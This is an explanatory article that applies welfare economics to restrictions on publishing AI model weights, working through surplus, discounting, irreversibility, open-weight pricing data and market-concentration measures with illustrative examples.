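# Welfare criteria for judging restrictions on publishing AI model weights

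## What a restriction on open weights is and what a welfare test asks

The core of an AI model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, is its weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them for anyone to download. A restriction on open weights is a legal or self-imposed limit on publishing weights or on using published ones. A welfare test is a way to judge such a restriction by its effects on users, sellers, and people who had no part in the transaction.

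Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at writing software and therefore also at finding flaws in other people's software. A hospital wants to run the model on patient records, a university wants to study how it works internally, and a criminal group wants to use it to break into computer systems. A regulator has to allow publication, forbid it or attach conditions. Once the weights are public, the regulator cannot choose which of the three gets them.

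Several real cases of this choice arose in 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that reportedly rivalled the best US systems at a fraction of the cost. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) said the White House was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models, while US technology firms petitioned against such limits. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that by November China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights.

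### What a download hands over

Weights are the numerical parameters that a model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer (roughly the definition given by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and some software can run the model without the developer's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. "Open source" is a stricter term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the two because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch with the weights alone. A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient from fully closed models to downloadable ones under various licences,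 but the download is the step that matters most for a welfare test because nobody can undo it.

A customer of a hosted service sends each request to somebody else's computer, while a downloader has the model itself. A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own machines, so that no patient record leaves the building. It can also change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. And it can keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a hosted model can change without notice, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*.

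Running an open-weight model costs money. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model released in 2024, needed at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the Llama model, so most people who want to use it will presumably rent machines or buy access from a company that hosts it. Much of the benefit of publication therefore reaches users who never download the weights.

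In return, the developer gives up control. On a hosted service, it can identify users, limit their usage, cut them off and fix a fault for everyone at once. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told GZERO Media that users of published weights can keep running an old version after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it. The developer can't recall those weights either. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that it can ask distributors to stop offering a model, but users keep their existing copies and can pass them on. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military uses that the licence prohibited.

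Even the strongest advocates of open weights concede that publishing them means losing control. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the July petition, acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It adds that intruders can breach closed models and that outsiders may not notice when those models fail. That seems right, so a regulator should not score the closed option as free of risk.

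### The forms a restriction can take

Proposals differ a good deal in what they would stop.

- A general ban forbids the publication of weights across the board, whatever tests of an individual model show.
- A capability threshold permits publication until a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, in cyberattack or biology for instance, and above that level forbids it or demands evidence of safety.
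- A delay with early access for defenders gives the model first to selected security teams and software maintainers, and releases the weights to everyone else later.
- Required safeguards oblige the developer to build protections into the model before publication, such as trained refusals or the removal of hazardous skills.
- A bar on foreign models stops domestic firms from using weights that come from particular countries or companies.

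Companies have adopted some of these restrictions, or something close to them, as company policy. DeepSeek has a threshold. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, gave defenders a partial head start by warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Examples of a general ban are harder to find. Critics accused the US developer Anthropic of wanting one, but it denied this and asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

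### Surplus, and who is left out of it

Economists measure the gain from a product by comparing what people pay with what they would have been willing to pay. For example, a model might review a contract using $1 of computing, and the only seller might charge $4 for the review. A law firm that would have paid $10 buys it and gains $6 of consumer surplus. The seller makes $3 profit, so the total surplus is $9, not counting any harm to third parties. A tenants' advice centre that would have paid only $3 does not buy the review, so nobody gets the $2 of surplus that sale would have produced. This is deadweight loss, the surplus lost when a price above cost prevents worthwhile use.

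Now suppose the developer publishes the weights and competition between hosts lowers the price to $1. The law firm's surplus rises to $9, the advice centre gets $2, and the seller's profit disappears. Users are $5 better off than before, but $3 of that is profit the seller lost, so only $2 is new value. Counting the whole fall in users' bills as a social gain from openness therefore mistakes a transfer for new value.

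On these invented numbers, publication improves static efficiency, the surplus that existing models yield at today's prices and access. Dynamic efficiency is the surplus that people create over time, once investment and innovation respond. Publication can reduce dynamic efficiency, since the seller's lost $3 might have helped to pay for a better model next year. It can also increase it, if people who build on the published weights make improvements that the seller would never have made.

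An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, patients are harmed when criminals use a model to lock a hospital out of its computers, and the public benefits when a volunteer uses the same model to fix widely used software. Developers have limited reason to care about either effect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a preprint that compares four release policies mathematically, defines a laboratory's objective as its profit minus a fraction χ of the harm. If χ is well below one, the laboratory will tend to take too little account of misuse. But the objective omits what users gain beyond the price they pay, so an unregulated laboratory could as easily publish too little as too much.

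### The welfare expression

Commey's expression for the welfare that a policy produces is simple enough to serve for restrictions in general:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The integral runs from the moment of decision, t = 0, into the indefinite future.

- W is the total welfare that follows from the policy.
- t is time, which it is convenient to count in years.
- b(t) is the yearly flow of benefit at time t. Total surplus belongs here, and Commey also includes things that prices capture badly, such as privacy, local control and resilience when a service fails. It can turn negative if a policy brings surveillance or dependency.
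- H(t) is the expected yearly flow of harm, including ordinary misuse.
- ρ (rho) is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms get less weight, and e^(−ρt) is the weight that results. At 5 per cent, a benefit 14 years away counts for about half as much as one today.
- I is the one-time irreversible loss, in expectation: the part of the damage that arises because nobody can recall copied weights, and that H(t) does not already contain.

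The last condition guards against double counting. A regulator would count the same harm twice if it put every future fraud into H(t) and then added a large I because the frauds cannot be stopped.

The test compares W with the restriction to W without it. If the yearly flows are constant, the integral reduces to (b − H)/ρ. For example, publication might add $3 billion a year in benefits and $2 billion a year in harm. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for any real model. The net gain of $1 billion a year, discounted at 5 per cent, is worth $20 billion today. Publication then passes unless it adds more than $20 billion of expected irreversible loss. A 1 per cent chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe would be enough to cancel the gain.

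The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Perhaps unexpectedly, greater concern for the future makes publication look better as long as I stays fixed, because at 2 per cent the same yearly gain is worth $50 billion. If the catastrophe would go on hurting people for generations, a lower discount rate also raises I, and the result can go either way.

Closed access can also cause irreversible losses. Commey mentions theft or compromise at the provider, political capture, and the simultaneous failure of services that all depend on one company. The preprint's baseline nevertheless sets irreversible loss at zero for controlled access and above zero for open weights, and the preprint then varies it. Readers who worry mainly about concentrated power will not accept this modelling choice.

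Irreversibility also affects timing. A regulator can withhold a model this year and allow its publication next year, but it cannot reverse a publication. Option value, the gain from keeping a decision open until more is known, favours waiting when useful evidence is on its way. Waiting also means that people forgo whatever net benefit they would have had in the meantime.

The expression does not specify whose welfare counts. Commey imagines a social planner who ranks outcomes for society as a whole. A national regulator may count only its own residents. A ban on foreign models can then look attractive because the lost profits fall abroad, even if the ban leaves the world worse off.

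### Compared with what

Both values of W depend on what everybody else does. The developer of a restricted model usually still sells access to it, so the hospital and the law firm can still use it in some form, and the benefit of publication is only what a download or a cheaper host adds. Harm is measured the same way. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the harm that open models add beyond what closed models and existing technology, including ordinary web search, already make possible.

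Substitutes, meaning other models or routes that give a user a comparable capability, can greatly reduce the stakes. If a rival abroad will publish an equally capable model in six months, and the first developer's release would make no further difference after that, publishing today changes only those six months. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the $20 billion benefit falls to about half a billion. The irreversible loss that the restriction prevents also falls to about 2.5 per cent of its former size, because the rival's release will cause the rest anyway. The sign of the answer therefore stays the same, except when defenders use the six months to prepare. The later release then does less damage, so the delay is worth more than calculated here.

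DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 uses a comparison of this kind. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company may publish a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model in a given risk area. A model that matches or exceeds that reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model is at the global frontier, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it has documented evidence of a sufficient margin below its red lines. The bottom tier is understandable, since a weaker model should add little to what attackers can already download. But each new release, from anyone, raises the reference for the next one, so a series of small steps could add up to a large one.

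Substitutes also reach some people sooner than others. Commey's central point is that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains public software has to wait for the official release. A restriction could then delay defenders more than the attackers it targets. Commey still does not conclude that publication is better in that case, because it also equips many less capable attackers who would otherwise have had nothing.

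## Benefits from cheaper and wider use

Nobody can sell access to a closed model without its developer's permission. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can host the model and sell access to it. These hosts did not pay to train the model, so they can profit at any price above the cost of computing, and they can win customers by undercutting each other. In theory, this competition pushes the price down towards that cost.

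Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers buy access to hundreds of models from dozens of hosts. It publishes prices and usage, counted in tokens, the roughly word-sized pieces of text that models read and write. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found sixteen hosts for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, but only two for OpenAI's closed GPT-5: OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Five hosts sold Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, so Anthropic presumably set it.

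Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the new hosts served open-weight models. But competition among hosts was uneven in late 2025, when 137 open-weight models had a single host and only 14 had ten or more. Hosts also charged different prices for the same weights, seemingly in part because some ran the model faster.

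Open-weight models are much cheaper on average than closed ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that closed models cost about six times as much, though the average prices they give elsewhere in the paper, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones, differ by a factor of eight. Some of that gap could exist because open-weight models are worse. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared models with the same score on a composite of capability tests, and open-weight models were still 87 to 90 per cent cheaper. In the 2026 journal version of that paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the difference at about 90 per cent. Even this difference overstates how much publication lowers prices if closed models offer reliability or support that the tests miss.

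Publication doesn't guarantee cheap access either. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that seven hosts already offered it on OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. The licence may be part of the reason, since a host that needs Moonshot's consent can't freely undercut it. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and according to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that limit.

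For comparison, Hugging Face's *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* gives output prices of $0.41 for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, an open-weight model, and $14 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2, though it says the comparison is rough. At its launch, Kimi K3 thus cost slightly more per output token than GPT-5.2, an older closed model. Prices from one day are weak evidence, and K3 is a very large model. Still, a regulator should read a release's licence before crediting the release with lower prices.

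### How much users save

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate the savings. Their data cover just under 1 per cent of the market for inference (running trained models for paying users) from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens and 96 per cent of the revenue. Yet open-weight models averaged about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, open-weight models took 13 weeks on average to match a new leading closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

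In their main calculation, Nagle and Yue took every closed model in use each week from June to August and looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If they found one, they calculated the saving from moving all of the closed model's usage to it. Otherwise they left usage unchanged. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding, and cost $0.18 per million tokens compared with $2.00. When several open-weight models qualified, they tried three rules for choosing among them (best performance, lowest price, best value), and they repeated the calculation on four benchmarks.

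Spending fell by between 57 and 80 per cent, with a median of about 71 per cent. Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion for 2025, which gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other savings rates and market sizes give a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

These totals are rough. The $35.1 billion is based on an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Menlo used a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies to estimate $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, and Nagle and Yue extended this to the full year by assuming exponential growth. They also assumed that OpenRouter's customers choose models as everybody else does, which they call a very strong assumption. They argue that this assumption probably makes their estimate too low, since people who join a platform built for switching between models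 should be unusually willing to try open-weight ones.

A bigger problem for a welfare test is that the $24.8 billion is money users could have saved by switching to cheaper models that were already available, but they kept paying for closed ones. Some may not have known about the alternatives, in which case the saving is real and better information would help them make it. Others may have wanted a supplier they could hold liable, or may have spent months adapting their software to one model. For them, switching would have brought a loss that the benchmarks don't measure. Nagle and Yue cannot tell the two groups apart. Nagle acknowledged to MIT Sloan's Brian Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that switching can be expensive in the short run, and the estimate leaves this cost out.

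So it would be wrong to count the $24.8 billion as a cost of banning open weights, because users are not currently making those savings. A ban could, however, prevent them from making these savings later.

Nagle and Yue also ran the reverse exercise, which comes closer to estimating what a ban would cost current users. They moved users of open-weight models to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending rose by only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the whole market. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) describes this as the extra amount consumers would have to pay if open models disappeared. He is the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open technology, so he has no obvious motive to understate the loss.

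The figure is small because open-weight models account for a minority of usage and many of them have a cheap closed rival, such as the lighter versions of Google's Gemini. These rivals also weaken the larger estimate, because some users could get much of the saving by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model.

But the reverse exercise holds the prices of closed models constant, and those might rise if open-weight rivals disappeared. According to Nagle and Yue's figures, users spend roughly $34 billion a year on closed models. An illustrative 4 per cent price rise would cost them about $1.3 billion more a year if they bought as much as before, which exceeds the top of the range. Nagle and Yue think cheap open-weight models probably hold down the prices of closed ones, but they don't estimate by how much.

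Both exercises also leave out several uses of published weights:

- Fine-tuned models, which companies adapt to their own work and which Nagle and Yue exclude from the data.
- Models that people run on their own machines, where no platform sees the usage.
- Spillovers to research and to later models.

Nagle and Yue say the value of fine-tuning and spillovers could exceed everything they measured.

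A ban on new releases would leave existing weights in circulation, so users would lose little at first. Larger losses might soon follow, however. According to Demirer and colleagues, none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February of that year.

Usage shares change just as fast. A chart by Demirer and colleagues shows open-weight models' share of tokens rising from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then falling back to 25 per cent by December, after a popular closed coding model from xAI had drawn users away. The August peak is somewhat doubtful, because the paper's introduction puts the share consistently below 30 per cent, and Nagle and Yue also put it below 30 per cent for the summer months. In any case, how much a ban would harm current users depends on the month in which the harm is measured, and all these figures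 predate Kimi K3.

OpenRouter's data also exclude people who chat with an AI model through an app. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who put the consumer surplus from chatbots such as ChatGPT at $97 billion. This estimate covers all chatbots, including closed ones. A restriction would put at risk only the part that depends on published weights, which the estimate does not separate out.

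### The same price rise under two standards

Nagle and Yue hold usage fixed in both exercises. But people use less of something when its price rises, and that drop in use causes the deadweight loss.

Let demand for automated contract reviews be Q = 12 − P, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of reviews in millions a year. Each review costs $1 of computing. With published weights, competing hosts charge $1. A restriction then leaves a single seller, who charges $6. (A seller free to choose the most profitable price would charge $6.50.)

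| Millions a year | Price $1 | Price $6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews bought | 11 | 6 | −5 |
| Consumer surplus ($) | 60.5 | 18 | −42.5 |
| Seller's profit ($) | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| Total surplus ($) | 60.5 | 48 | −12.5 |

The restriction reduces consumer surplus, the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price, from $60.5 million (½ × 11 × 11) to $18 million (½ × 6 × 6). Of this $42.5 million loss, $30 million is a transfer to the seller, who now earns $5 on each of 6 million reviews. The remaining $12.5 million (½ × 5 × 5) is deadweight loss on the 5 million reviews that users no longer buy.

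This restriction costs $42.5 million a year if a regulator counts only consumers, but $12.5 million if the regulator counts total surplus. If it prevented $20 million of misuse a year, it would therefore fail the consumer standard but pass the total surplus standard on the same facts. The welfare expression in the previous section uses total surplus, so the relevant cost there is $12.5 million.

The seller's location also matters. If the users live in a country with no AI developer of its own, the $30 million goes abroad. A government that considers only its own residents then counts the full $42.5 million as a loss, even if it uses total surplus.

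In this example, Nagle and Yue's main method would give a saving of $30 million when the price falls from $6 to $1, which is too low because it ignores the new users. Their reverse method would add $5 to the price of all 11 million reviews and give a loss of $55 million, which is too high because some users would stop rather than pay.

How far off these figures are depends on how strongly usage responds to price. Demirer and colleagues looked at daily price changes among hosts of the same model and found an elasticity just above one, meaning that when a host cuts its price by 10 per cent, its sales of that model rise by slightly more than 10 per cent. Much of this increase could be customers switching from other hosts. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, compares different models and associates a 10 per cent lower price with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. But expensive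 models tend to be better, so this comparison understates the response to price. A regulator needs to know how much less AI people would use if all AI prices rose, and neither estimate measures that.

### Who gains

Cheaper models are unlikely to benefit everyone equally. In the pricing model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, users who value AI little switch to a cheap open-weight model, while those who value it highly stay with premium products. The closed seller then cuts its prices for users in the middle to keep them, so some people would benefit from published weights without using an open-weight model.

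A low value in this sense means only that the user is willing to pay little, which may reflect a small budget. The tenants' advice centre in the previous section would pay less for a contract review than the law firm would, but the review might matter more to the centre's clients.

Nagle told Eastwood that countries with little to spend will turn to open models, and that if those come only from China, America's influence in the market may shrink. If he is right, a US restriction might change who supplies poorer countries with open-weight models more than it reduces their access to them.

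For users with strict privacy rules, price is often irrelevant. If a hospital may not send patient records to an outside company, it can't use a closed model hosted by one to process them, however little the model costs. The reverse exercise gives everyone a closed alternative, so it leaves out what such a hospital would lose without open-weight models. Some companies avoid open-weight models because they think their data would become public, which Nagle calls a misconception.

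Economists can take account of who gains by using distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. A common formula is

weight = (average income / the person's income)^ε

where ε (epsilon) expresses how much less an extra dollar matters as people get richer. At ε = 0 every dollar counts the same, which is ordinary total surplus. At ε = 1, a dollar for somebody on a quarter of the average income counts as four. At ε = 2 it counts as sixteen. The choice of ε is partly an ethical one, so data alone can't settle it.

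In the contract-review example, suppose the seller's profit has a weight of 1 and the consumers' loss a weight of w. The weighted cost of the restriction, in millions of dollars, is then 42.5w − 30, which is 12.5 if w is 1 and 55 if w is 2. If w is below about 0.7, the restriction counts as a gain because it moves money from richer consumers to the seller's poorer owners.

Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as mainly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage. When such a firm saves money on AI, the benefit may go to its customers, staff or investors. A high welfare weight is easier to defend for a rural clinic than for this market as a whole. A regulator should therefore estimate the gains to particular groups before weighting them, and publish the unweighted result as well.

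### The hardware limit

Free weights are of little use to people who can't run them, and Kimi K3 is an extreme case. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document that accompanies the weights, states that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI hardware, Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that do most AI computing.

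The recommendation of sixty-four processors is for efficient service, and the model will run on fewer. AMD ran it on eight of its own processors, without trying to maximize speed. Hyperstack later ran its own test on hardware rented at a spot price of $64 an hour, a discount rate for spare capacity that the provider can usually take back. At that rate, running such a machine continuously would cost about $560,000 a year.

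At the launch price of $15 per million output tokens, the $64 that rents the machine for an hour would buy about 4.3 million tokens from a host. Input charges aside, paying a host is cheaper than renting the machine for anyone who needs less output than that per hour, and few small organisations will need that much. They get cheap access to a model of this size only if hosts compete to provide it, so the problem with Moonshot's licence applies here too.

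The privacy benefit shrinks as well. A rich hospital might buy the machines, but a poorer one would have to rent them or settle for a smaller model that fits its own computers. Renting keeps patient records away from the model's developer, but the records still leave the hospital. If the hospital uses a smaller model, its benefit should be measured by what that model can do.

For these reasons, the date of publication is a poor guide to when the benefits start. Commey treats access to a model like K3 as effective only when the necessary hardware is also available. Customers of the seven hosts had both on the first day. A clinic that must keep its data in house may wait years for affordable machines, and a welfare calculation should discount its benefit for the delay.

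## Effects on market concentration

The seven hosts that offered Kimi K3 on its first day were all selling a model that one company had trained. To run it they needed AI processors, and a single firm supplies about 86 per cent of those, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Publishing weights can thus bring new sellers into one part of the AI market and leave another as concentrated as before. It helps to divide the market into layers:

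- Chips and cloud: some companies make the processors, and others rent them out from data centres.
- Model development: companies train new models.
- Hosting: companies run trained models and sell access to them.
- Applications: companies build products on top of models, such as a contract-review service.

Some firms work in several layers at once. Google, for instance, trains models, hosts them and builds them into its own products.

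### Where open weights add competitors

Open weights most clearly increase competition in hosting, since anyone with the hardware and a suitable licence can enter the market. However, *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that hosts of the same models differ in speed, reliability and answer quality. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not predict answer quality. Buyers who can't judge quality will find it hard to take their business away from a bad host, so hosts may compete less than their number suggests.

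Published weights give application companies a cheaper starting point and a way to avoid depending on a rival. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) 2024 report on open weights, notes that an established developer may cut off a start-up that threatens its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model and also competes with its customers' products. Without cutting customers off, the developer may give them slower responses or fewer features than it gives itself. It wins over some of their users but loses fees when those customers close down or move to another supplier. In Besanson's analysis, treating customers worse is profitable when the developer earns high margins on its own product, and less profitable when customers leave readily. Published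 weights should make leaving easier. Besanson's estimates for particular companies are illustrative, but the trade-off doesn't depend on them.

The effect on model development is much less certain. NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models substantially, because few organisations can afford the computing needed to train one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment that governments initiated, put the cost of a leading model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. It also described how an early lead reinforces itself, partly because developers can train new models on data from users of the old ones. The 2026 edition has no chapter on market concentration.

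NTIA wrote before DeepSeek and Moonshot had shown how close an open-weight developer could come to the leaders. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent tests. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of organizations creating open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number creating closed ones. These newcomers can study and adapt published models instead of starting from nothing. But having to compete with free models might deter a company from training a new closed one.

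### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a score of 2,500 corresponds to four firms.

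Suppose three closed developers have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450. An open-weight model then takes 20 per cent of the market, drawing from the three developers in proportion to their shares, and ten hosts of equal size sell access to it.

| Share of the market (%) | Before | After, open share credited to its developer | After, open share credited to hosts |
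|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer A | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Closed developer B | 35 | 28 | 28 |
| Closed developer C | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Open-weight model | 0 | 20 | 10 hosts with 2 each |
| Index | 3,450 | 2,608 | 2,248 |
| Equivalent equal firms | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The hosts' count, 2,248, reflects the choice buyers have today, because if one host raises its price, they can get the same model from nine others. The developer's count, 2,608, reflects who decides what the model can do and whether there will be a better one next year. It also suits a licence like Kimi K3's better, since large hosts that need the developer's consent are not fully independent competitors.

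Most of the fall in the index in this example comes from the arrival of a fourth developer. If the newcomer had kept its weights closed and still won 20 per cent of the market, the index would have fallen to 2,608. Publishing the weights accounts for the remaining 360 points. A restriction that drives the open developer out of the market therefore raises the index from 2,248 to 3,450, while one that only makes it sell closed access raises the index to 2,608, provided it keeps its customers. It may well lose some if they came for the low prices offered by competing hosts.

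Measured concentration depends heavily on the data used. Akimitsu calculated an index of 1,149 for model usage on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, when no developer had a share above 19 per cent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a fall from 4,558 to 2,086 for the market in hosted models, which is still above the 1,800 line, while the OpenRouter figure is below it. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, so its figure probably understates concentration in the wider market.

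Concentration scores rise further down the supply chain, and publishing weights does not lower them. Akimitsu gives 1,410 for cloud services, 4,174 for the fast memory that AI processors use, and 8,100 for advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins memory and processor. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that step scores about 10,000.

Even a market with a dozen developers can depend almost entirely on two countries. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, and US developers accounted for about 33 per cent. These figures cover one platform at one point in time, and usage shares there change quickly.

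The concentration index is a poor measure of market power on its own. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. A regulator still has to ask what would happen if the largest firms tried to charge more.

### Discipline from a small rival

A market is contestable if established sellers can't raise prices much without losing customers to a rival, even a small one, who is ready to take them. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the software blogger Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines and thinks many users would switch to these models if the leading developers raised prices fivefold overnight. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open-weight release can restrain a closed developer's prices even if nobody switches. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored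 prices in China since early 2025, including for users who never adopted its models.

The contract reviews from earlier sections show how this could work. Suppose hosts sell reviews by an open-weight model for $1, and the law firm considers each one worth $3 less than a review by the closed model. The closed seller can then charge the firm at most $4. If moving to the open-weight model would cost the firm another $1 per review in staff time, the limit rises to $5. In general,

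highest closed price = open price + value of the quality gap + cost of switching

The open-weight model limits the price here even though it makes no sales. But if the firm valued the quality gap at $20, the limit given by the formula would be too high to affect a seller who wanted to charge $6.

The theory of contestable markets assumes that a newcomer can enter without large unrecoverable costs. Alderson acknowledges that training a leading model badly violates this assumption. Hosting an existing model comes closer to meeting it, because someone has already paid for the training. The threat of entry therefore disciplines the market for models of roughly today's quality, but this effect weakens as published weights fall behind the leading models.

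Buyers' behaviour suggests that open-weight models often place only a loose limit on what closed developers can charge. Closed models kept about 80 per cent of usage in Nagle and Yue's data despite costing several times as much. *State of AI* describes a divided market in which closed developers keep their pricing power for critical work and open-weight models take high-volume, lower-value tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, though more now try several. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) points to another reason for loyalty, which is that models differ in kind as well as in quality, so a more expensive one can suit some buyers better. Two of Google's Gemini models brought new usage to the market without clearly taking it from others.

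None of this disproves contestability, since closed developers might have charged even more without the threat of entry. Their response to new open-weight models would be more informative. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports measurable price cuts by closed competitors after each major open release, but prices were already falling very fast, so the timing of the cuts is weak evidence about their cause. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a finding that open models' share of one marketplace rises and falls with their relative price and capability, which at least shows that some buyers compare open and closed models.

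Closed developers can also earn money from the services they sell with the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that competitive pressure currently falls mainly on the model itself, which is one part of a larger bundle of services. It cites one programmer's estimate that coding help costs roughly $10 an hour with a top American model but under 50 cents with DeepSeek. If customers still pay the $10, they may be paying partly for the tools and the relationship with the supplier. Competitive pressure is thus probably strongest for routine work and weakest where mistakes are expensive.

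### What a competitor needs besides weights

The most developed case against expecting much from open weights is by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*. They argue that even if knowledge of how to build models spreads, a few large firms will dominate, because they control complementary assets: the other things a company needs to turn an invention into a product that people buy. They name six:

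- computing infrastructure for training
- the capacity to run models reliably for many users
- safety and governance systems
- tests for comparing models
- large collections of training data that are not public
- feedback from users that improves the next version

The leak of Meta's Llama weights in March 2023, about a week after the company began taking requests for access, was close to a natural experiment. Universities and small companies quickly built on the weights, and by the end of that year 30 per cent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups derived from Llama or its direct descendants. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still widely adopted, so the leak led to more innovation without much change in which companies had the customers.

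Azoulay and colleagues find the same pattern in older industries. Two firms still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after key patents expired. Google's nominally open Android software greatly helped phone makers and app developers, but few companies have used it to launch a competing operating system. Azoulay and colleagues expect AI newcomers to end up mostly in the application layer too.

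Evidence since 2024 counts somewhat against this forecast. Open-weight developers from China now have a large share of usage on OpenRouter, and Akimitsu's index for that platform is well below the US threshold. However, newcomers should do unusually well on OpenRouter because it gives them one of the scarce assets, a route to paying customers. Azoulay and colleagues also allowed that complementary assets could lose value, for example if cheaper methods of adapting models reduced the need for computing.

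Azoulay and colleagues' argument gives little support to restricting publication. If open weights can't break up a group of dominant developers, a ban might do little damage to competition among developers, but it would still eliminate the companies that host open models and many that build applications on them. Azoulay and colleagues want governments to widen access to the scarce assets, for instance by having research funders buy computing in bulk and share it among universities.

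### Weights published to help another business

Azoulay and colleagues think the best hope for open competition may be a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to gain an advantage elsewhere. Suppose a customer will spend $10 on a task that needs a model and some computing. If the model's developer charges $6, at most $4 is left for computing. If the model is free, the companies that sell chips and cloud services can compete for the whole $10.

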